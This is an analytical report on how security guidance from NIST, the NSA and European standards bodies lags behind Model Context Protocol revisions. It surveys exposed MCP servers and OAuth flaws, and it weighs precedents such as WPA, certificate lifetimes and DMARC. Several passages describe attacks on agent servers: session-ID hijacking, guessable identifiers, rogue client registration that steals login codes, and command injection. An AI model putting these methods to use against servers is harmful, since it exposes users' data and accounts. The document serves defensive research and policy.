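| 23 October 2025 | | CEN and CENELEC announce a shorter procedure |
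| 19 November 2025 | | Commission proposes postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties |
| 25 November 2025 | Changes how clients identify themselves | |
| 8 January 2026 | | NIST requests information on agent security |
| 5 February 2026 | | NIST's concept paper on agent identity |
| 17 February 2026 | | NIST launches the AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| 7 May 2026 | | Actual start of enquiry on prEN 18282 |
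| 18 May 2026 | | NIST summarises the comments on agent security |
| 20–21 May 2026 | Locks the text of the next revision (21 May) | NSA guidance on MCP (20 May) |
| 28 July 2026 | Removes sessions | |
| 2 August 2026 | | Original start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 27 August 2026 | | NIST's first post on agent identity |
| 15 September 2026 | | NIST finalises guidelines on protecting tokens |
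| 27 October 2026 | | NIST's second post on agent identity |
| 9 November 2026 | | NIST's draft catalogue of attacks |
| End of 2026 | | Target for finishing the European standards |
| 2 December 2027 | | New start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | | New start for high-risk systems built into other products |

The first five versions of MCP came out over 630 days, about five months apart on average. The shortest gap was 84 days, and the longest, which ended with the July revision, was 245 days.

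| Document | Start | Publication | MCP revisions in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's summary of comments on agent security | 8 January 2026 | 18 May 2026 | None |
| NIST's practice guide on agent identity | 5 February 2026 | Not yet | One so far |
| European standard on AI cybersecurity | May 2023 | Not yet | Five so far |

NIST can finish a short document between two revisions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but a full guideline takes longer. Eight years passed between the last two full editions of SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guideline. At its average pace, MCP would go through 18 revisions in that time. The count for the European draft standard, prEN 18282, looks worst, but it is the least important because the draft does not cite MCP.

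### Why the European standards are late

In May 2025 Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), who has chaired the joint committee JTC 21, expected most drafts to reach public enquiry from the third quarter of that year. He expected the committee to deal with the comments by early 2026, a few months before the high-risk duties began. CEN's *prEN 18282* page shows that the cybersecurity draft started its enquiry 253 days after the planned date, and MCP published a revision during that delay.

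Adam Leon Smith, one of Nannini's co-authors, blames the delay on the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the organisations writing them, and the need for agreement in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. Some of the law's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. In a later post, Smith also cites disputes over working methods, participation and governance.

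CEN and CENELEC responded by letting a draft that does well in the enquiry skip the national bodies' formal vote, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee deals with the comments in the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts. Six of the seven main AI Act drafts, including prEN 18282, had yet to enter enquiry in early 2026, so these are probably the same six.

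Publication will not immediately give companies legal protection. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will start reviewing each standard only after it is published. The 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems leaves time for this review, but it also prevents authorities from enforcing the Act's cybersecurity requirement against such systems until December 2027. If MCP revisions continue at their past pace, two or three more will have been published by then.

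Late standards can create uncertainty for companies and raise their costs. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of some important products may do their own assessments only if they apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a European certification scheme. Without a cited standard, these makers will probably have to pay an outside assessor, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

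### Dated and undated references

A formal document can cite a protocol with a dated reference, which covers only the edition it names, or an undated one, which always means the latest edition. The drafting rules of ISO and IEC allow undated references only where the committee can accept all future changes. US federal regulations must use dated references because a citation covers only the edition that the government approved. NIST can use either kind in its guidelines because they are not regulations.

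If NIST had told federal agencies in spring 2026 to follow MCP's revision of 25 November 2025, its guideline would have been out of date by the end of July, when a newer revision had replaced that one. According to the release notice from Model Context Protocol (2026), all four of the project's top-tier software development kits supported the new revision on its first day. An agency could still have bought software for the old revision, since clients and servers may support several versions, but it would have been asking suppliers to maintain a design that MCP's developers had replaced.

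If NIST had written "the current version" instead, MCP's Core Maintainers would have changed the agencies' obligations on 28 July without a decision by anyone in government. The July revision mostly tightened the authorization rules, but an undated reference would have bound the agencies to a weaker rule just as automatically.

The text of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision may change even after a government standard has cited it by date. MCP's version rules allow compatible changes to the current revision without a new date, and they guarantee that its text will stay the same only after a newer revision has replaced it. A government that wants to cite a fixed text therefore has to cite a superseded revision.

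NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) cites four pages of the November 2025 revision by date and links to the specification once without a date. The dated links lead to the text the NSA read, but the undated link will probably lead to a different text after July. Old pages can instead direct readers to an outdated version. A copy of Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* page at the project's earlier address names the first version, from November 2024, as the current one.

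### What the July revision did to existing advice

Under the November 2025 revision, a client first sent the server its protocol version and capabilities in a handshake. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client attached to every later request. A company running several copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or have all the copies share session records. Since July, every request has carried the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy can answer it.

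Session IDs were a security risk because a poorly designed server might treat the ID as proof of who was calling. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes an attacker who obtains someone's ID and makes calls in that person's name. The attacker can also use the ID to place a malicious message in a queue shared by several copies of the server, one of which then delivers it to the victim's client. The project therefore required servers to check authorization on every request and use IDs that nobody could guess, and it recommended tying each ID to a user.

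| Advice for the November 2025 revision | After 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make session IDs hard to guess and tie them to a user | The protocol has no sessions |
| Check the client's version and capabilities in the handshake | There is no handshake; check each request |
| Guard against servers that prompt the user unexpectedly | Servers may ask for input only while handling a client's request |
| Read the body of each web request to see which tool it calls | A header names the tool, and servers reject requests whose header and body disagree |
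| Record events through MCP's own logging feature | New software should use other logging tools |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | Unchanged |

The change list from Model Context Protocol (2026) also shows that some features lasted only briefly. The November revision introduced a message telling a client when the user had finished a step outside the application, such as a login on a web page, and the July revision removed it. Anyone who began writing a guideline on that feature in December would have had less than eight months to finish it and see it used.

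Removing sessions from the protocol did not remove the danger that the session rules addressed. A server that needs to keep information between requests now creates its own identifier, which the model passes back later. The manager's accounts server might open a draft expense claim, return the number 4127 and require that number with each receipt. If it numbers claims in order and does not check who owns them, an attacker can send 4128 and alter a colleague's claim. *The New MCP Specification*, by Akamai researchers Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, warns of this kind of attack and notes that the specification tells developers to verify such data but sets out no standard method. Akamai has a commercial interest because it sells protection for MCP traffic, but the risk follows directly from the design.

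An organisation that deleted its session rules in July would have lost a protection it still needed. A more general rule, that no identifier a client presents may give access to another user's data, would have covered both the session ID and the claim number.

Most of the NSA's guidance was general enough to still apply. None of its nine headline recommendations, which include checking inputs, isolating tools, keeping logs and scanning networks for unprotected servers, depends on the features that MCP removed. Its remarks on session hijacking and on servers that start requests now apply mainly to older software. Better contact with the MCP project would have helped the NSA more than writing faster, because the project had already made its plans public. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate and described the new design as completing a plan the project had published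 in December 2025, five months before the guidance.

Industry guidance becomes outdated in the same way. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper on MCP security (2026) is based on the June 2025 revision and the latest revision at the time of writing. The July revision has since replaced both.

### An interim standard for Wi-Fi

Wireless security offers a precedent for releasing part of a standard early. In August 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published the attack that broke WEP. WEP encrypted each packet with a fixed secret key combined with a 24-bit number that it sent unencrypted. Some of these numbers revealed information about the key, so an eavesdropper who collected enough packets could recover the key.

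The IEEE did not finish 802.11i, its replacement for the WEP security protocol, until June 2004. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an association of manufacturers, took the parts of the draft that were ready, named them Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) and began certifying products in spring 2003. Buyers could therefore get a repaired product about 20 months after the attack on WEP instead of 34.

Many owners of older equipment gained more from WPA. It used a different key for each packet, rejected packets that an attacker had recorded and sent again, and added a check against tampering. Because it still used RC4, the same cipher as WEP, manufacturers could often add it to existing devices through a software update. The full 802.11i standard used AES, which many older devices could not run fast enough.

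That compatibility also preserved weaknesses. Old chips could run only a simple tampering check, which an attacker might defeat by guessing. WPA therefore required a network to shut down for a minute if it detected two forgeries within a minute, and an attacker could use this rule to keep the network offline. In 2008 Martin Beck and Erik Tews showed how to decrypt some short packets and inject a few false ones. By 2015 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens could exploit flaws in RC4 to attack WPA within about an hour. The IEEE had deprecated WPA's encryption method in 2012, but many routers still offered it to support old devices.

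Releasing WPA as an interim standard was a good decision because most users would otherwise have spent another year or more on WEP, but it lacked a firm end date. It worked partly because the Wi-Fi Alliance drew on the formal standards body's draft, so the interim and final standards shared much of their design. NIST has no draft agent protocol to draw on, so it would have to base an interim document on MCP's text.

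### Three ways to close the gap

A government body can state in its formal document a property that should last across protocol revisions, and leave the details to the protocol. NIST did this with phishing resistance, and NIST, NSA and CISA took a similar approach in October when they wrote that they expected new technical solutions to "reshape the details of implementation". The Model Context Protocol's one-server rule for tokens is such a property, and the July revision still requires it. But a property does not specify what a developer should build, and two assessors may disagree about whether a product has it, so someone still has to write a test for each new revision.

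An interim profile, which narrows a general standard to fixed options for one use, would give developers more detail. For the July revision, NIST could publish a few pages that require authorization where MCP makes it optional, set maximum token lifetimes, and explain how to protect identifiers such as the claim number. The profile would cite the revision by date and, unlike WPA, state when it expires. NIST would have to keep writing such profiles, and small suppliers might struggle to follow them.

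NIST already separates stable rules from changing details in cryptography. Its standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, refers to other documents that list the approved algorithms, and NIST can update those lists without reopening the standard. A similar list could name the MCP revisions that agencies may use. A standard could then cite the list without a date, and the government would still control which revisions are allowed.

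Scheduled review is the easiest remedy, but a weak one if it follows the calendar. With an annual review, a guideline could be out of date for most of a year. It would be better to start a review whenever an MCP release candidate comes out. Developers had 68 days between the last release candidate and the final text. NIST took comments on its concept paper for 56 days and on its request for information for 60, so a normal consultation would take up nearly all of that time. NIST could not revise a guideline in the remaining days, but it could publish a short notice listing the advice that no longer applied.

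MCP's maintainers have also made it easier for formal standards to keep pace. A policy they adopted in July normally requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, or 90 days in exceptional cases. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that each deprecation must also come with migration instructions or a statement that none are needed. Sessions had no such notice period, because the maintainers removed them in the same revision that introduced the policy. Twelve months is enough for NIST to issue a supplement, though probably not a full guideline. The maintainers say they do not intend breaking changes to be the norm, and if they keep to that, the five-month average between revisions will make the problem look worse than it is.

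The best combination seems to be a general rule supplemented by a dated profile that expires. The rule would remain useful if the profile were late, and developers could consult the profile to learn how to meet the rule in their version of the protocol.

### The case for going slowly

Some people involved in formal standards think publishing too soon is a greater danger than publishing too late. MCP's experience supports this view. Its maintainers overhauled the first authorization rules after 84 days, and a year of consultation would have exposed the mistake before the rules were published.

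The dispute over Europe's faster procedure raises the same concern. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their worry is reasonable. If a national body finds a security error during an enquiry and the draft still passes, CEN and CENELEC may publish the standard with the error and correct it only in the next version. Until then, a company could rely on the faulty text, and if the Commission missed the error and cited the standard, the company would have a presumption of conformity.

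Taking longer to write a standard does not guarantee that its errors are caught. The flawed WEP protocol was part of a formal IEEE standard. 802.11i took years to write, yet in 2017 Vanhoef published an attack that exploited a flaw in how it sets up keys, which reviewers had missed for 13 years. A standard that is drafted slowly can also leave out recent knowledge. Nannini and colleagues write that a major survey of attacks on agents and a widely used list of agent threats both came out too late for the January working draft of prEN 18282, although the standard was still months from publication.

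Outside reviewers and working software probably matter more than the length of the procedure. Formal committees usually bring in a wider range of people, but they may finish a text before anyone has built a product from it. Rules on prototypes and conformance tests prevent this in MCP. Developers will quickly find incompatible software in a ten-week trial, but they are less likely to discover that a consumer cannot understand an approval screen or that a rule conflicts with data protection law.

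If CEN and CENELEC published the European enquiry comments they postponed to the next version, researchers could count how many identified real security faults and how many of those faults the old procedure would have fixed before publication. A high count would support the committee members who objected. If most of the comments concerned wording, the formal vote probably added delay without improving security.

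Researchers could record whether each serious design fault in MCP came to light before the release candidate, during the trial period or after release. They could also check whether each government recommendation was still correct one year and two years later. The NSA's nine recommendations have passed only one such check, the July revision, and they are fairly general. Checking advice as specific as a maximum token lifetime would be more useful. Researchers would also need data on attacks, because outdated guidance does real harm only if organisations that follow it suffer breaches that current guidance would have prevented.

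## Whether security requirements are adopted without compulsion

MCP's specification and most of NIST's guidelines are voluntary for private companies, so their effect depends on how many developers choose to follow them. Researchers can partly measure this for MCP, because anyone can send a request to a public server and see whether it requires a login.

### What the specification asks for

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a public server that requires no login breaks no rule. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, even a web-based server that offers authorization only SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. Some researchers overstate this requirement. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, writes that the June 2025 revision made OAuth compulsory for all hosted servers. But Cruz, in *It's 2 AM*, a post from the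 security company Bitsight, quotes the optional wording from the version in force at the end of 2025. A count of open servers therefore shows how many owners chose not to require a login or forgot to add one, not how many broke the rules.

*Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) counts 275 clauses in the mid-2025 MCP specification and classes only 21.5% of them as binding on every product. It treats a conditional MUST as optional, so a rule that binds everyone who uses OAuth would fall outside the 21.5%. The low figure therefore doesn't mean MCP's security rules are weak, but many of them apply only if a developer decides to have a login.

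### How many servers are open to anyone

Search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys continually scan the internet and record which services answer. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched FOFA and Shodan for traces of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. It sent each one an MCP handshake and identified 7,973 working servers. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg), a study by the security company Knostic, found 1,862 servers through Shodan and checked a sample by hand. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including code repositories and registries, in four rounds in July 2026.

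Sohail took 29 servers from the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts servers. Only 76 of the 179 were reachable. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* covers servers that organisations have exposed to the internet from their cloud accounts.

| Study | Servers counted | Share open without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119, checked by hand | 100% |
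| Wiz | Exposed servers in cloud environments | About 70% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 41% |
| Padilla | 464, in one round | 23% |
| Sohail | 76 | 9% |

The shares differ so much mainly because the samples differ. A scan that recognises a server by its reply to an anonymous request will miss many servers that refuse such requests, which probably explains Goldberg's 100%. Sohail's 9% is low because 56 of the 76 servers were on Smithery, which puts a login in front of the servers it hosts. Padilla's best-known figure, that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, is easy to misread because the audit excluded servers that answered with an authentication error, and some of those without OAuth used API keys or other fixed secrets.

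Cruz found about 1,000 open servers but did not count protected servers for comparison. Many open servers are harmless. Some that Cruz found only gave AI applications access to a product's public documentation, but another offered a tool for deleting programs running in a company's computing cluster. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one let anybody query more than 5,000 customer records.

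Some servers that look alarming may be decoys set up to attract attackers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026, about 90 of which advertised tools with names such as "run_command". One listed what looked like a company's production passwords and keys, but Censys thinks it was probably a decoy. Censys recorded what the servers advertised but never ran any of the tools, so its figures don't show what the servers would do.

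Wiz went further and called some tools. About 42% of the exposed servers returned real data, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system, including one that disclosed a named person's retirement balance. These results come closest to measuring harm. But Wiz sells cloud security. It also doesn't say how many servers its percentages are based on, so readers can't judge how precise they are.

### Flaws behind the login

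A login does not help much if the server implements it badly. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 30% of servers used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, which NIST advises against for agents. The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, at least one in each.

The most common flaws, affecting 96.6% of the 119, involved automatic client registration. An attacker could register a program with a familiar name and the attacker's own return address, then send a victim the genuine login page. If the victim approved, the code that unlocks the account would go to the attacker. Another group of flaws, affecting 85.7%, included accepting a login without the secret verifier that makes a stolen code useless.

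These 119 servers are probably worse than average. The researchers could only test servers that allowed automatic registration, which MCP has since demoted to a fallback, and they excluded 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls. Some of the flaws violate only a SHOULD, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. For example, authorization servers SHOULD warn users when a login reply will go to a program on their own computer. The result still reflects poorly on voluntary adoption, because the owners of these servers had chosen to use OAuth and got part of it wrong.

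Most of the publicly reported flaws in MCP software have little to do with authorization. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the main public database of software flaws and confirmed 24 that concerned MCP, disclosed up to February 2026. Of these, 21 were critical or high in severity. In 18 cases the software failed to check its input, so an attacker could, for example, enter a command in place of a file name. They traced only three of the 24 to gaps in the protocol. Three of the critical flaws were in a server that Anthropic itself published for the version-control program Git. This sample can't show how common flaws are, but it suggests that full compliance with MCP would have prevented only a minority of those reported.

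Automated scanners give very different estimates of how common flaws are. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners flag 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts it checked by hand were real. *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser), a Trend Micro study of more than 19,000 code repositories, rated only 4.1% of the flaws reported by an AI system as exploitable. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and flagged 11.1% for a serious weakness, then lowered the estimate to 7.6% after checking a sample by hand. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057, or about 1.2%. The lower figures are more believable than 97%, although each study looked for different weaknesses and could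 have missed others.

Large companies' servers often inherit their behaviour from the development kit. *MCPGuard* (2026) reports on 32 public servers from companies including Adobe, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, all written in TypeScript. All 32 accepted two kinds of malformed data in the opening handshake, a gap the researchers had first found in the kit. A third test could be run on only 21 of the servers, and 15 of those rejected the bad request. Accepting a malformed web address in a handshake may be harmless, but the pattern suggests that adding a check to the kit would affect more servers than adding a written requirement to the specification.

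### How quickly servers take up a new revision

A server can have a good login and still run an old revision of MCP. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) picked 1,000 entries at random from the official registry and sent each one a new-style and an old-style request on 24 October and again on 24 November, three and four months after the July revision. Among servers whose style could be determined, the share that answered only the old-style request fell from 79.7% to 72.9%.

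Part of that fall came from old servers that stopped answering. Of 422 servers that had used only the old style and whose style could be determined both times, 27 (6.4%) had added the new style a month later, and none of those had dropped the old one. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain, and without that domain the share was 2.7%. Seventeen of the 27 had responded to the new-style request in October by requiring a login, so some may have supported the revision already.

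In earlier scans, Censys found that 89.4% of servers used the March 2025 revision, while Wiz found that nearly all used the original from November 2024. The scanners may have caused this difference, because Model Context Protocol (2025) required a server to return the version the client requested if it supported that version. A scanner that requests an old version will therefore usually get that version back. Wang and colleagues requested the November 2025 revision, and 338 of the 523 servers that responded in November confirmed it.

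Voluntary uptake of the July revision is slow but not negligible, and one operator's decision accounted for more than half of the observed upgrades. Older security rules spread similarly, when a few organisations that controlled access to something valuable began to require them.

### Browser makers and web certificates

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which a company called a certificate authority issues after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. The authorities and the browser makers agree on minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum, which they founded in 2005. The forum cannot punish anyone, but a browser maker can remove an authority from the list its browser trusts. People who visit websites with that authority's certificates then see a warning instead of the site. In 2011 intruders used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates,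 including one for Google. The browser makers removed DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust after the company repeatedly failed to follow the rules.

In 2020, browser makers imposed a limit on certificate lifetimes that certificate authorities had voted down. A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen certificate, but it forces website owners to renew more often. In September 2019, Google asked the CA/Browser Forum to cut the maximum from 825 days to 398. All the browser makers that voted were in favour, but most of the authorities that voted were against, so the proposal failed. In February 2020, Apple announced that from that September Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and Google and Mozilla followed. The authorities had to comply because their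 customers would not buy certificates that the main browsers rejected.

In April 2025 the forum approved a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum certificate lifetime much further. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Nobody voted against the proposal, although five authorities abstained. The authorities may have concluded from what happened in 2020 that voting "no" achieves little. They also had less to object to, since free software now renews certificates automatically and many authorities sell tools that do the same.

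### The US government and its own domains

A government can compel its own agencies to adopt security requirements. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave civilian federal agencies 120 days to encrypt traffic to their public websites. It also gave them a year to adopt DMARC, a system in which a domain's owner publishes how receiving mail servers should handle messages that falsely use the domain's name. The owner can ask servers to do nothing, treat the message as suspicious or reject it, and the directive required agencies to choose rejection.

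The White House ordered encryption for federal websites in 2015, but many agencies missed the deadline at the end of 2016. A 2017 directive from the Department of Homeland Security added monthly progress reports, and the department scanned the agencies' domains itself. By industry counts, roughly a fifth of federal domains had any DMARC record when the directive came out. A year later, about three quarters had a DMARC policy telling recipients to reject forged mail. Large private companies, which the directive did not cover, adopted DMARC much more slowly.

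Private senders also came under compulsion in February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require a DMARC record from anyone who sent their users more than about 5,000 messages a day. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail fell by 65% that year. But the two companies accepted records with a policy of taking no action against messages that failed the check. Their rule got many more senders to publish a record, while the directive got agencies to have failing messages rejected.

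### From a British code to a law on connected devices

In October 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code for makers of connected consumer products, such as cameras and smart speakers. The first of its 13 guidelines was a ban on default passwords shared by every unit of a product. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Britain's AI security code later followed the same route to become EN 304 223.

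Few manufacturers followed the code voluntarily. Under its second guideline, companies should give researchers a way to report security flaws. Outsiders can check whether they do by looking at company websites. In annual counts for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, roughly one manufacturer in ten did this in 2018 and just over a quarter did in 2022. Parliament passed a law that December, and it took effect on 29 April 2024. In that year's count, the share was roughly a third.

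The law made only three of the 13 guidelines compulsory. Manufacturers may not use shared default passwords, must publish a contact for reporting flaws and must say how long they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The counts cover manufacturers around the world, many of which may not sell in Britain, so they probably understate the law's effect. They also show some growth before any law, though manufacturers knew from 2019 that the government was considering one.

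### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States chose a voluntary label for the same kinds of product. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024, with criteria from NIST, to help shoppers recognise safer devices. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025, after the FCC's chairman opened an inquiry that year into its ties to China. At the end of 2025 the programme had no lead administrator and no product carried the mark.

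It is therefore hard to say whether shoppers would have rewarded manufacturers for the label. Singapore's label, which began in 2020, has attracted several hundred products, but Singapore also requires Wi-Fi routers to meet the label's lowest level. The American label may also become compulsory for some products, since a June 2025 executive order kept a plan to require it by 4 January 2027 on consumer devices sold to federal agencies.

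| Requirement | Who compelled it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates valid for at most 398 days | Browser makers | Limit of 825 days; most authorities opposed a cut | Practically universal for new certificates from September 2020 |
| DMARC on federal domains | US government, for its own agencies | Roughly a fifth had any record | About three quarters rejected forged mail after a year |
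| A way to report flaws in connected devices | UK law | About 10% of manufacturers in 2018, just over 25% in 2022 | Roughly a third in 2024 |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Nobody | No labelled products | No labelled products by the end of 2025 |

### Who could refuse an insecure agent or tool

The companies that make AI applications are in the position closest to that of browser makers. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could make its applications refuse any server that offers private data without a login, or that still runs an old revision. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced support for the July revision across its products, and Anthropic could later set a date for dropping the old one. Wang and colleagues advise clients that want to reach most servers to keep supporting the old style, which suggests that the first company to drop it would lose access to many servers. Apple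 could go first in 2020 because few websites were willing to lose every iPhone user, but if Claude refused a server that ChatGPT accepted, some users would switch.

An application's refusal to connect would also protect the wrong party in some cases. Wiz points out that one generic client can talk to every MCP server. If the manager's accounts server were open to the internet, an attacker could write a client in an afternoon and connect even if Claude refused to. The refusal would help only by inconveniencing legitimate users until the owner fixed the server, so it wouldn't help with a forgotten test server, which has no legitimate users.

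Hosting platforms can close that gap because they control the server's connection to the internet and can refuse to publish a server without a login. In Sohail's sample, none of the 56 reachable servers on Smithery was open, compared with 7 of 20 hosted elsewhere. The platform's default may not explain the whole difference, because the sample is small and developers who care about security may prefer Smithery.

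The number of platforms that would need to act is less clear. Sohail found 85.5% of the reachable servers behind Cloudflare's network, but the sample contained mostly Smithery servers. In the much larger Censys scan, Amazon, the biggest provider, had 22.4% of services, and the top eight networks had about half. A rule at a few large providers would therefore leave out many servers, though probably fewer of those belonging to big companies. Compulsory logins also make outside inspection harder. Sohail reports that outside researchers could not check the tools on 83% of the reachable servers for hidden instructions because those servers required a login.

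Registries could refuse to list a server until its owner passed a check, but they do little of this now. Li and Gao found weak vetting and weak ownership checks across six registries. Kraishan found that 370 servers in the official registry had moved to a different host while keeping their names, and the registry does not notify existing users of such moves. It also keeps no record of what each tool does, so it could not detect a tool for reading expense claims that began to delete them. By October the official registry held nearly 50,000 records, too many to inspect by hand. Users might lose little under stricter rules, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects in six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. But an MCP server works without a listing, so a registry has less power over it than a browser has over a website.

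Federal buyers could refuse to buy an agent that lacks its own identity or accepts tokens meant for other services. The government could also issue a directive, like the one from 2017, covering the agents and servers that agencies run themselves. Neither measure would apply to a hobbyist's server or a company that sells nothing to the government, but both could begin without a new law.

All of these gatekeepers would find some security requirements hard to check, a difficulty that the earlier ones mostly avoided. A program can read a certificate's expiry date or a DMARC record in less than a second, and can check nearly as easily whether a server asks for a login. But it cannot check from outside whether an agent has more access than its task needs, or how well a model resists a prompt injection written for it. The precedents therefore support compulsory logins, short token lifetimes and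 current protocol revisions, but provide much less evidence about the harder requirements. To enforce those, a gatekeeper would need auditors or a trusted test laboratory, which would make refusals slower and easier to dispute.

Compliance also needs to be easy. Free automatic renewal made short certificate lifetimes manageable for small websites, and MCP's development kits could make login requirements manageable too by turning logins on by default.

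### Does NIST guidance become compulsory in practice?

Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts, government buyers and insurers to make NIST guidance effectively compulsory. If they do, the guidance might not need a gatekeeper. Their digest gives no evidence for this expectation, but NIST's older guidance provides some.

The evidence is clearest for purchasing. In 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information in contractors' systems, and the Defense Department required its contractors to implement it by the end of 2017. Many contractors signed contracts with this requirement but did not meet it. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined had not consistently implemented the controls. The department then developed a systematic check, the certification scheme whose cost ACT | The App Association complains about, and began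 writing it into contracts in November 2025, ten years after NIST published SP 800-171.

Purchasing rules can also weaken. From 2022, the White House budget office required software suppliers to declare that they followed NIST's secure development practices. In January 2026, it withdrew the requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

The prediction about lawsuits has less support. An American court can treat NIST's guidance as evidence of what a careful company would do, but most data breach lawsuits are dismissed or settled before a court decides that question. Some states instead use NIST's work to protect companies. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company has a defence against certain claims after a breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or another listed standard, and the law expressly sets no minimum. A Texas law on AI, in force since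 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. Such laws reward companies for following NIST's guidance but do not require them to follow it.

Insurers tend to insist on particular measures and care less about which document recommends them. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could ask about agents' tokens in the same way. It could also decline to cover the risk, and would then have no reason to ask how a customer's agents log in. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general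 liability policies.

Wallsten and Oh Lam are therefore mostly right about companies that sell to the government, provided somebody checks that the companies comply. Other companies face weaker and less certain pressure to adopt the requirements. For agent identity, that pressure cannot seriously begin until NIST publishes its practice guide, because courts, buyers and insurers have no finished text to cite.

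### What measurement would settle the question

Wang and colleagues have already worked out much of the method. They chose servers at random, kept every one in the count even after it stopped answering, and went back to the same servers a month later. Repeating the older scans instead would make it hard to tell a change in security from a change in the sample, because 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round of Padilla's scans had disappeared three days later.

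To learn whether compulsion matters, researchers would need to compare servers that face it with similar ones that don't. Suppose one hosting platform announced compulsory logins and a comparable platform did not. If 40% of servers on each were open at the start, a study would need about 350 servers per platform to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points afterwards. It would need more if a few operators ran many of the servers, as in the panel of Wang and colleagues. The platforms could also record which open servers hold private data. Outsiders can't find this out without calling tools they may not be allowed to use.

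NIST's planned guide would allow a second comparison. Researchers could record how a group of companies log their agents in before the guide appears and again one and two years later, separating federal suppliers from the rest. If both groups adopted the advice at about the same rate before any contract required it, the case for voluntary guidance would be much stronger. If only suppliers adopted it, and only after agencies wrote it into contracts, the purchasing requirements would explain the change. Much of this information is internal to companies, so researchers would have to rely on audits or insurers' questionnaires. They would also need to count break-ins, because login rules do not stop prompt injection.
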